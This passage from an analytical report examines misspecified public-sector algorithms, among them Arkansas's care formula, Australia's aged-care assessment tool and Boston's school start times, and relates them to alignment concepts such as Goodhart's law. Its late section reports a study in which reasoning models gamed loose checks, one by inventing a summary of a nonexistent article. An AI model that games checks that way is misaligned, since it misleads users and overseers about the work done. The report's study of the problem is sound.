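In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen stopped the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. He did not rule on whether the formula's hours were right. The department proposed an emergency rule that same week to keep the formula. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, and the department appealed, according to another Associated Press (2018) report. The state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding 5-2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

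The department also had little freedom to go back to relying on nurses' judgment. A federal official told it that the Medicaid agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. In 2019 the state changed to a new assessment and a table of standard times for tasks such as bathing. The table is also a rule, but a family can read it and dispute it line by line.

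Johnson and colleagues count the formula as abandoned, and describe a recipient who asked the state to turn it off when nobody there could explain why the recipient's hours had been cut. But Arkansas is a poor example of software that its deployer judged a failure even though it met its specification, because the coding errors meant the formula only partly met its specification, and the department defended it until the courts intervened.

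### How Australia's tool sets a funding level

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has been compulsory since November 2025 for older people who want government-funded help at home. *Aged care single assessment system*, a notice of a possible audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), puts the contracts with assessment organisations at 1.5 billion Australian dollars over five years. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

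An assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances and may use any of 11 established clinical tests, for example of memory or depression. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe how the algorithm then works, in three layers:

1. It uses the answers to rate what the person can do unaided.
2. It considers how well the person's existing support already meets those needs.
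3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support.

Suppose two women both need help to shower. One lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, and the other lives alone, so the second layer can distinguish them. If the woman who lives alone also has dementia, the third layer may add to the difference.

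The result is one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, a place in a more basic programme, or no continuing help. SLC's *Support At Home Packages*, a care provider's guide, describes level 1 as minimal support for independent living and level 7 as intensive daily care. A separate algorithm rates how urgently the person needs help.

HelloCare (2025) reported that the department says the tool is not artificial intelligence because it follows rules set out in law. This is only partly convincing, since the rules cover the tool's first two layers but not the third. That layer consists of regression equations, in which the weight of each factor is estimated from data, and an official noted in October 2025 that the rules did not contain them.

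The data behind the algorithm also included human judgement, because experts used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need, according to Open Forum's critical article *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The tool therefore reproduces earlier human assessments, as Franglen's program at St George's did, and nobody has published a study of how well its results predict the care people turn out to need. The article adds that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because assessors rarely need every test and a small error in one may not change the level.

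### Why assessors lost the override

Assessors had more discretion under the previous system, which had four levels of home-care package. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024) presents a grid of needs and levels as an aid to clinicians' expertise. Guidance for the new tool initially gave assessors discretion too. In May 2025 it still allowed them to accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare, and the software had buttons for doing so.

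The department removed this option just before the launch. An updated manual, released on 31 October 2025, let assessors depart from the result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They were not allowed to use the button to move somebody from, say, level 3 to level 4. The department made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests. It also planned to monitor how often assessors used the button and to raise any misuse with their employers.

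The department did not allow changes because officials concluded that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets criteria for each level, did not let an assessor approve any level other than the one the criteria gave. This makes the case almost the reverse of Robodebt, where the law did not allow the calculation. But the legal reason explains only why assessors had to follow the rules, which the government wrote and could have written to let assessors depart from them.

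The department's better argument is equal treatment. It says the algorithm ensures that people with similar characteristics and needs get the same funding, and that money for aged care is limited. If assessors raise some people's levels and the budget stays the same, others must wait longer or get less. Those who gain may also be the ones with the most persistent families, or whose assessor works for a generous organisation, so preventing such changes protects people who have nobody to argue for them.

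The same argument is popular in government. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Australia's disability insurance scheme is moving towards software that generates each person's budget from an assessment of their needs.

### What the department had tested

The department's main evidence is a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It tested the questions to gather data for building the algorithm. The department also points to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that led to changes in the algorithm. But Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials told a Senate hearing nobody had consulted the public on the final version. Officials also confirmed that the algorithm was not trialled live before the launch, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged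 care*, a statement by The Nationals Victoria, an opposition party.

These accounts are compatible. A trial can show that assessors understand the questions and fill in the form, and 200,000 more forms can help adjust the equations, but neither can show whether the people the finished algorithm put on level 4 could manage at home with level 4 care.

The department hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to judge whether the 2023 data were good enough, and Taylor Fry was more cautious than the department. The consultancy mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and advised running such systems for a while without letting them affect funding. Its remit did not include judging whether the algorithm was good enough to replace the human decision. It also found that assessors had used each of the tests for incontinence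 and depression on fewer than 3% of people (under 660). That was probably because few people met the conditions for those tests, but it left little data on people with these problems.

In late 2025, the department told assessors that they could no longer change the result. Its talking points cited the 22,000 assessments as the basis of the algorithm but did not include Taylor Fry's advice about the human decision-maker.

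### Requests for review

A person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 such requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Politicians described the increase as nearly sixfold, a figure that compares about seven months of requests with twelve.

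By early June the department had finished with 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department upheld or changed, it changed 59%. That share is high, but it covers only people who were sure enough of their case to ask for a review and see it through. If assessments continued at about the 2024–25 rate, fewer than 1% led to a review request. The true error rate could be far from either figure, since frail people may not know they can ask for a review. New law, a new programme and months of bad publicity may also have encouraged more people to complain.

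The successful reviews are also ambiguous. Reviewers have to apply the same rules as assessors, so many of the changes probably corrected mistakes in filling in the tool. If so, the successful reviews understate disagreement with the algorithm, because reviewers may be unable to act on that disagreement.

Complaints also came from outside the review process. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed a letter asking for human oversight. In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

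### The Ombudsman's finding

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main criticisms were that assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not see how the system turned answers into results.

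The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for published business rules, explanations in plain language and a route to review. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In October 2025, before the new rules took effect, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm almost a year later, on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman was not yet sure that experts could use that information to reproduce anyone's result.

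The investigation is good evidence that the department ran the system badly. It provides almost no evidence about how many people are on the wrong level, because it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman did discount the department's testing record, because the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

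The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which in government replies usually means it has not agreed. It pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Motor neurone disease and the case for discretion

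Motor neurone disease destroys the nerves that control movement, often within a few years. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to account for the urgency of such cases. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with the disease who had asked for more support and whose assessor could not change the result.

Two hypothetical patients show how a consistent rule can assign the wrong level of care. A man with stable arthritis and a man in the early stages of motor neurone disease can both walk slowly, dress with some help and cook a simple meal. If the tool records only these abilities, it assigns both men the same level. In six months the first man's needs may be unchanged, while the second may be unable to stand or swallow safely. A low level is right for the first man but badly wrong for the second, and no rule based only on these abilities can assign them different levels.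 An assessor who knew their diagnoses would see the difference immediately.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the remedy is to add the missing fact to the tool's inputs. The government did something like this on 3 June 2026, when it announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease. Everyone with the disease would then get the same treatment, which isn't guaranteed when staff use discretion. But the route came seven months after the tool became compulsory, and only for a disease with an organised charity and sympathetic senators. The charity, MND Australia, asked for clinical judgement to take precedence over automated decisions and for priority for everyone whose condition progresses rapidly. Someone with a rarer disease would have to wait until enough people had suffered from the same omission.

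Whether an override would reduce errors overall depends on how assessors use it. Suppose the algorithm gives 900 people in 1,000 the right level and 100 too low a level, and that assessors can spot and correct 70 of the 100. They will also raise some people who were already on the right level:

| Correct results that assessors wrongly raise | Errors corrected | Errors added | People on the wrong level |
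|---|---|---|---|
| No override allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 120 |

The override reduces the number of errors as long as assessors wrongly raise fewer than about 8% of the correct results. Counting errors treats them all alike, but leaving a man who can't swallow on too low a level of care is much worse than giving somebody an extra hour of cleaning. This difference in harm favours an override, though a fixed budget counts against it, because assessors in the second row would raise 115 people and those in the third row 160.

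Nobody has published these figures for the Australian tool. The department may have been able to estimate them from the 2024–25 assessments, if the records showed where assessors had disagreed with the algorithm and why. When the department removed the override, it also lost the easiest way to find cases the rules had missed.

Barring staff from changing the results may not have removed their discretion. Assessors can still change the answers they enter, and one who thinks a result is wrong has a reason to describe the person as slightly less able. There is no evidence of how often this happens. If this became common, care levels would again vary with the assessor, but the department could no longer see the variation and would be adjusting the algorithm with unreliable answers.

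### Amended and still in use

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, as the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) announced. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the result was wrong. It has not become law and must also pass the lower house, where Labor has a majority.

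The aged care minister, Sam Rae, had said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". As the Senate passed the bill, he promised that the government would design its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government then announced an escalation process for complex cases, though Liao reports that the algorithm would still determine the funding. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of that year.

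In an interim report in late November, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, and blamed faulty scoring for severe delays in care, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

An exceptional-circumstances route is a reasonable compromise in principle, because it would limit the number of wrongly raised levels and leave a record of the cases the rules had missed. But a second decision takes time, and people with motor neurone disease have less time than most. How well the route works will depend largely on who can start a review and whether the reviewer can set a different level or only send the answers back through the algorithm.

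The government has therefore amended the system rather than withdrawn it. The tool probably meets its specification of giving the same level for the same answers, though outsiders have not yet confirmed this by reproducing its results. The Senate and the Ombudsman, which do not run the tool, have criticised it severely. The case does not meet this report's requirement that the deployer judge the system a failure, because the department that runs the tool still defends it.

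## Is a deployer's withdrawal good evidence of failure?

When a deployer stops using a system that did what its specification asked, it is tempting to conclude that the specification was wrong. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The system met its specification.
2. The deployer withdrew the system because its results departed from what the deployer intended.
3. The deployer's intent is the right standard for judging the results.

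The first two are enough for misspecification in the usual sense, since the system followed its instructions but missed the intent behind them. The third matters because a deployer can want something bad, and a specification that frustrates that intent may benefit everyone else. Boston's plan to change school start times gives reasons to doubt all three.

### Boston's new school times

In 2016 Boston's public school district spent $120 million on buses, more than a tenth of its budget. Each bus served several schools, so start times were staggered at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, writes in The Regulatory Review that the district had last restructured these times in 1990 and that wealthier, whiter schools had benefited from later starts. About three quarters of high school students started before 8 am, which is bad for teenagers' sleep, and a third of elementary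 students finished after 4 pm.

In 2017 the district held a contest for software to plan bus routes and start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The district wanted more high school students to start after 8 a.m. and fewer elementary students to finish after 4 p.m. It also wanted lower costs, a fair distribution of start times and provision for students with special needs. Officials had also considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal, but they told the School Committee that the other goals had taken priority.

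On these measures the plan did very well. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that it would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%, and saved $12 million a year. The second part of Ellen Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular hour. Under the old times, 39% of white students started in that hour, and no other group was more likely to start then than at any other time.

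Boston's plan would have changed start times at 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), officials had to move elementary schools earlier to keep bus costs down while high schools moved later. Some young children would have gone from a 9:30 start to 7:15.

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that nearly 9,000 people then signed a petition, five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and the council's president, Michelle Wu, said she would vote against the schools' budget. On 15 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, still called the policy "sound". A week later he dropped the new times. The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community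 rebuke* printed his letter, in which he said the schedule would have achieved its academic goal but caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Few deployers write so plainly that they had to withdraw a system even though it met its goal. However, the district never ran the schedule, so all the figures for it are projections. The district did use the team's bus routes, which cut its fleet by 7%.

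### Vague specifications are easy to meet

The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) judged that the algorithm "had done all the city could reasonably ask". This is true of the numerical goals but less clear for fairness, because the district had asked for start times that were "equitably and efficiently balanced" without settling what equitable meant. Ellen Goodman lists three possibilities: sharing the unpopular start times equally, sharing the disruption equally, or taking account of which families most needed a particular time.

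The plan did well at sharing out start times, and the district's own analysis found that it spread the changes evenly across racial groups. But it did badly at accounting for families' different needs, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, which the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, issued with two other groups. The groups argued that the same change would hurt parents of colour more because they more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. They also pointed out that over two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students would start before 8 or after 9. This is compatible with the 54% figure because that figure covers students of all ages, and older students got most of the good times.

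The district's stated goals also included "accommodating community feedback". Anyone who takes that phrase seriously could say that the plan never met its specification.

The same difficulty affects other cases. A police force that asks for a list of people at high risk of violence can declare success with any list that beats chance. The danger is greater when an outsider has to reconstruct the specification afterwards, because the easiest one to write is a description of what the software did, which any software would meet. Chappidi and Singh mention an Italian algorithm for teachers' job transfers that was so poorly designed that nobody could evaluate it, and the government then abandoned it.

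St George's avoided this problem by choosing its measure of agreement before it relied on Franglen's program.

### Reasons for withdrawing a system

Chang's phrase "than we intended" may not settle the second premise, though it seems to. Officials had the list of new times before he sent his letter of 15 December defending the policy. The times did not change in the following week, but the district held a round of public meetings and heard from many angry people.

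One explanation is that officials learned at these meetings how much stability mattered, and so what they themselves wanted. This fits Michael Jackson's view that people work out their requirements partly by objecting to what they are shown. The district's earlier consultation reached about 10,000 people but did not show them clearly how the new times would affect their own children.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people convey their aims badly in a single attempt. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) used language models to play principals, parents and other people with a stake in school times. Each simulated person had fixed preferences and discussed a schedule for ten schools with an AI system that could run an optimiser. These discussions ended with the best possible schedule for that person 65% of the time, compared with 17% when the simulated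 person had to try to fit everything relevant into one message. No real parents took part, and real parents may also change their minds, which would make a specification written in one go even less reliable.

The other explanation is that officials still wanted the schedule but could not risk a fight over it, particularly with the budget at stake. Chang would probably have written much the same letter either way. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, presents the project as a success in *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* and writes only that the new times did not become a reality "for a number of reasons".

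Organisations' public explanations for withdrawing a system can also be incomplete. Johnson and colleagues suspect that organisations withdraw some systems because of shareholder pressure and financial forecasts but give other reasons.

A withdrawal is not always final. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Some of the practitioners whom Chappidi and Singh surveyed said their organisations would probably return to abandoned projects if they had more time or staff. In such cases the organisation may never have changed its mind about the specification.

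### The people who have to live with the result

Boston's officials and the families they served wanted different things, and the families disagreed with each other. After-school care for two children at one centre cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. For such a family, the cost of an earlier finish could outweigh any benefit of the new schedule. A family with a teenager who had to be at school by 7:30 might well have preferred the new schedule. The teachers' union welcomed Chang's decision but acknowledged that it would be difficult news for families who had been happy about later high school starts.

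On the day of the withdrawal, the Boston Globe published "Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", by Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union. They blamed the city's political process for the priorities it had set. The MIT team then asked to meet them and showed them a photograph of the protesters. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that nearly all of the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. He came to think that the new schedule was better overall and that the city had given in to pressure.

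Ito is right that the loudest objectors may not have been the people with the most to lose. But the photograph is weak evidence about what other families wanted, because parents with inflexible jobs are less likely to attend a School Committee meeting. The civil rights groups, who were worried about those parents, opposed the plan too. After the withdrawal, they still wanted high schools to start later, but with less disruption, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*.

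The third premise therefore fails in Boston whichever explanation of the withdrawal is correct. If officials were right to want the original schedule, dropping it was a mistake. If they were wrong, the schedule was bad because it went against the families' interests, which would have counted even if Chang had ignored them. Withdrawing the schedule also left the old inequalities in place, much as Amsterdam went back to biased caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check.

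### Bad systems that stay in use

A satisfied deployer can keep a harmful system for years, so continued use is poor evidence that a specification is sound. An example with invented figures shows how deployers can both keep systems with wrong specifications and withdraw systems with sound ones. Suppose 100 systems have met their specifications, but 20 of those specifications are wrong. Deployers withdraw 6 of those 20 systems (30%) and 8 of the other 80 (10%), the latter because of cost, elections or bad press.

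| | Withdrawn | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | 6 | 14 |
| Sound specification | 8 | 72 |

Learning that a deployer has withdrawn a system more than doubles the chance that its specification was wrong, from 20% to 43%, but the specification is still more likely to be sound. More than twice as many badly specified systems are still running as have been withdrawn.

Boston's schools may have kept using an algorithm that failed. In 2014 the district introduced another algorithm from MIT, which gave parents a list of schools based on where they lived and on test scores. It was supposed to make access to good schools more equal, but a study the district commissioned found that it had not done so and had "diminished integration", according to Boston magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found*. The Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts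 that assignment system fails city’s minority students* adds that the district had also implemented the system badly, so the algorithm may not be the only cause. The district was still using it when the study came out, four years after its launch. The start-time plan lasted 16 days after the School Committee's vote, perhaps because parents could see a 7:15 start at once and didn't need a study to detect it, as they would for a gradual loss of integration.

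Of the 40 systems that Johnson and colleagues studied, 16 were still in use despite campaigns against them. One was Takaful, which Jordan uses to allocate cash payments. A campaign doesn't prove that a system is harmful, but some practitioners also have doubts about systems their own organisations keep. Practitioners told Chappidi and Singh about five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had kept developing. One practitioner had warned a client that the software might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". New York renewed ShotSpotter, which shows that the police department was satisfied with it, but not that the contract measured the right thing.

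### Withdrawals that nobody reports

Publicly reported withdrawals are also unrepresentative. Chappidi and Singh found ethical concerns in 81 of the 91 abandonments they took from a database of AI incidents, and a lack of resources in only 4. They also surveyed practitioners about 17 projects that the practitioners had abandoned or thought their organisations should have abandoned. Of these, 3 involved ethical concerns and 9 involved a lack of resources.

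The difference is unsurprising given how the researchers found the cases. People add a system to an incident database because it has caused a controversy, whereas a team that quietly gives up on a project has no reason to tell anyone. The survey is too small to show how common each reason is, and the researchers recruited participants mainly through professional networks. But it suggests that the public record exaggerates the role of scandal in withdrawals.

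The record of withdrawals probably also leaves out some of the best decisions, which are to stop before building a system. One practitioner's team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations but had no complete record of which vessels were offenders. They could have used news reports or a list of illegal fishing vessels as a proxy, but they stopped while they were still defining the problem. The makers of an algorithm to predict criminality abandoned it only after they had built it. If more teams stopped before building, there would be fewer misspecified systems, but hardly anyone outside those teams would know why.

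### Evidence that the specification was at fault

A withdrawal on its own shows that a deployer preferred to do without the system at the time, after weighing its results against the cost and trouble. To show that the specification was wrong, investigators need evidence that separates problems with the specification from the deployer's other concerns.

One useful kind of evidence is a record of the neglected aim from before anyone complained. Suppose such records exist for four of the six withdrawn systems in the table with wrong specifications, and for one of the eight with sound ones. A withdrawn system with such a record then has an 80% chance of having had a wrong specification, up from 43%. The lawyers' 2014 warning about Robodebt is a very good record of this kind. Boston's record is harder to use as evidence of a wrong specification, because it shows that officials had thought about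 stability and decided that other goals mattered more, so the specification accurately expressed what they wanted at the time.

An even more convincing test is to change only the specification and see whether the problem goes away. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the care-management score, where a new target removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. Boston could have run its optimiser again with a limit on disruption. Ito suggests a rule against very early finishes, such as 1:30 pm, and Wu wanted no school to move by more than an hour in a year. Since the median change was an hour, her limit would have ruled out the new times at up to about half of the schools. It might also have used up much of the $12 million saving, which would have been worth knowing before the district gave up.

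San Francisco came closest to trying this. Its school district worked with some of the same designers, whose two main objectives were to limit disruption to families and to limit transport costs. They also gave parents, principals and officials tools to explore different schedules. According to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the district changed the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year.

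Drossman and colleagues, one of whom helped design both cities' schedules, say that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded. Ellen Goodman allows that the changes may have been unacceptable to too many families, however well anyone explained them. San Francisco's experience doesn't show which explanation is right, because the city gave disruption more weight and involved people more closely at the same time. But it does provide evidence that Boston lacks, because about 27,000 parents and staff answered a survey in 2022 after living with the new times, whereas Boston's families could only react to a list of them.

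## What kind of misspecification these cases show

Once there is good evidence that a specification was wrong, it helps to know how it was wrong, because a remedy for one kind of misspecification may not fix another. Alignment researchers have named several kinds, but most of the names come from work on systems that learn or search on their own. In the cases here, people usually chose the target, and much of the harm came through staff, law and procedure.

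### Specification gaming

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, retell a standard example of *specification gaming*, where a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming more broadly, as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation. In one of the study's eight settings, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. According to the prompt, a loose check would look for an answer to every task in the right basic format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented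 a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model in the study, mostly releases from 2025, gamed its specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

The care-management score arguably fits the broader definition, since it predicted cost well and nobody intended it to pass over sicker Black patients. But specification gaming is hard to prevent because a system searching for a high score may find a strategy its designers never imagined. The care-management score involved no such strategy, and Robodebt's software only did a division. In the boat race, by contrast, somebody trying to win would have earned points and finished, so the problem appeared only when a program searched for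 more points.

Boston's optimiser did search through a huge number of schedules, but it found no loophole either. High schools really would have started later.

People had more opportunity than software to game these systems. ShotSpotter's supplier could have raised its score in New York by sending false alerts, though there is no evidence that it did. Australian assessors can alter the answers that determine a care level, even when they cannot change the level itself.

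### Outer and inner alignment

*Outer alignment* is the match between the objective developers train a system on and what they want. *Inner alignment* is the match between that objective and what the trained system pursues. Suppose developers reward a robot for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green. If they wanted the robot to fetch something from the maze, outer alignment has failed. Inner alignment has failed if the robot has learned to head for green things rather than exits, but nobody will notice until it meets something green that isn't an exit, such as a wall.

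The hospital wanted to find need, but the model predicted cost, which is a failure of outer alignment. In the earlier split of the error into Ŷ − Y and Y − Y\*, this failure is Y − Y\*. The other term, Ŷ − Y, is not necessarily a failure of inner alignment, because a model can predict badly without pursuing some other goal.

Amsterdam's Smart Check looks most like an inner alignment failure, because it passed its fairness test and then showed the opposite bias in use. But nobody has shown that it learned a goal other than the one it was trained for, and chance or a change in the applicants could explain the reversal. Robodebt and Stanford's vaccine formula involved no training, so inner alignment does not apply to them.

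Outer alignment doesn't cover all of the remaining cases, because a better training objective would not have changed the result in two of them. HMRC's list of people with no recorded return flight was a reasonable way to choose whom to write to, but families lost money because HMRC stopped their payments before writing. Chicago's Strategic Subject List identified people in unusual danger, but the police did not know what to do with the list.

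Some requirements also concern how an institution reaches a result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* models objectives that depend only on outcomes, and assumes the true objective is too complex to write down exactly. This model leaves out Robodebt's legal problem, which did not depend on whether the debt amounts were right.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which aiming at a measure can spoil it:

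| Version | What goes wrong | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for error | Robodebt, the child benefit check |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal | Boston's school times |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes its link to the goal | PRECOBS, LASER |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | New York's ShotSpotter contract, at least potentially |

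The regressional version needs only an imperfect measure. Let the measure M be the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance, a case that scores 4 on M will have, on average, a G of 2 and noise of 2.

Robodebt worked similarly, because under-reporting and uneven pay both produced the gaps it flagged. If 50 of 1,000 claimants under-reported and another 200 reported correctly but worked for only part of the year, a system that flagged every large gap would flag 250 people, 200 of whom had done nothing wrong. HMRC's check selected for missing travel records in the same way. The actual errors were worse than random errors because they fell mostly on particular groups, such as casual workers and families in Northern Ireland.

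The care-management score fits less well. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, even at scores well below the cut-off, so selecting the highest scores did not create the bias.

Boston illustrates the extremal version. Start times and bus costs may be adequate measures of a timetable when only a few schools move, because that causes little disruption. The optimiser chose a plan that moved 85% of schools, and at that scale disruption mattered more to many families than anything in the objective. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect in machine learning, where a developer leaves a term out of a model because it is small in the available data, and selection then moves to a region where the term is large.

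In their example of the causal version, a builder uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then slow the wind. Patrols could likewise scare burglars away and make a correct PRECOBS forecast look wrong, and officers could raise a LASER score by acting on it.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. A deployer therefore needs to know about the measure's worst errors as well as its average error. Robodebt's department had not modelled either of them.

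### Why no contract covers everything

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's objective with a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Ideally the two would sign a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that such a contract is usually impossible. Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

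Their paper lists reasons why contracts are incomplete and matches most of them to reasons why designers misspecify rewards. The cases here supply examples of nearly all of them:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Parallel in designing an AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every contingency | Unforeseen side effects | Stanford's formula gave no exposure points to residents without a fixed location |
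| Thinking and drafting are expensive | Engineering effort is expensive | HMRC postponed its payroll check because experienced staff were unavailable |
| Nobody can observe or verify the condition | Developers can't build the reward they want | Medical records have no entry for need |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward | Amsterdam's developers wanted another year |
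| The parties leave disputes to a third party | Designers do the same | Ofqual left some errors to appeals |
| One party hides what it knows | No close parallel | Robodebt officials left a legal warning out of a proposal |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are cautious about the last row because designers do not bargain with machines. But in an institution, the people who write a specification bargain with ministers, other departments and suppliers. An official who reveals a legal problem may lose the project, much as a seller who mentions a defect may lose the sale.

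They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete objective. Sometimes that means designers should reward a measurable task less than they could. Economists give the example of a teacher who is paid by test scores and neglects creative problem-solving because it is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. New York's ShotSpotter contract did the opposite by penalizing only missed gunshots.

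People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. A human worker with an equally brief contract will walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might fire her and other people would blame her. She would probably feel guilty too. These consequences amount to an *implied term*, a part of the agreement that nobody wrote down. She rarely needs a judge to tell her what the term is, because she can predict the ruling.

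The right answer also depends on the situation. The vase may be sacred, or the boxes may contain medical equipment that trauma patients need so urgently that nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think programming a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that AI will instead have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, as the worker does, and count that against an action.

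Many of the institutions in these cases already employed people who could prevent harms the specification didn't mention. Arkansas nurses could add hours of care for something unusual about a household, and Australian officials could get payroll records from an employer. Automation took away much of this discretion, so tribunals and courts had to deal with what the specification missed. They were slower, and a ruling in one case helped other people only if the agency applied it to them. The department running Robodebt did not apply rulings this way.

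The comparison with contracts is weakest on who can object. Both parties to a contract agree to it, and either can go to court if it goes wrong. Benefit claimants and patients had no part in writing these specifications, and many did not know they existed.

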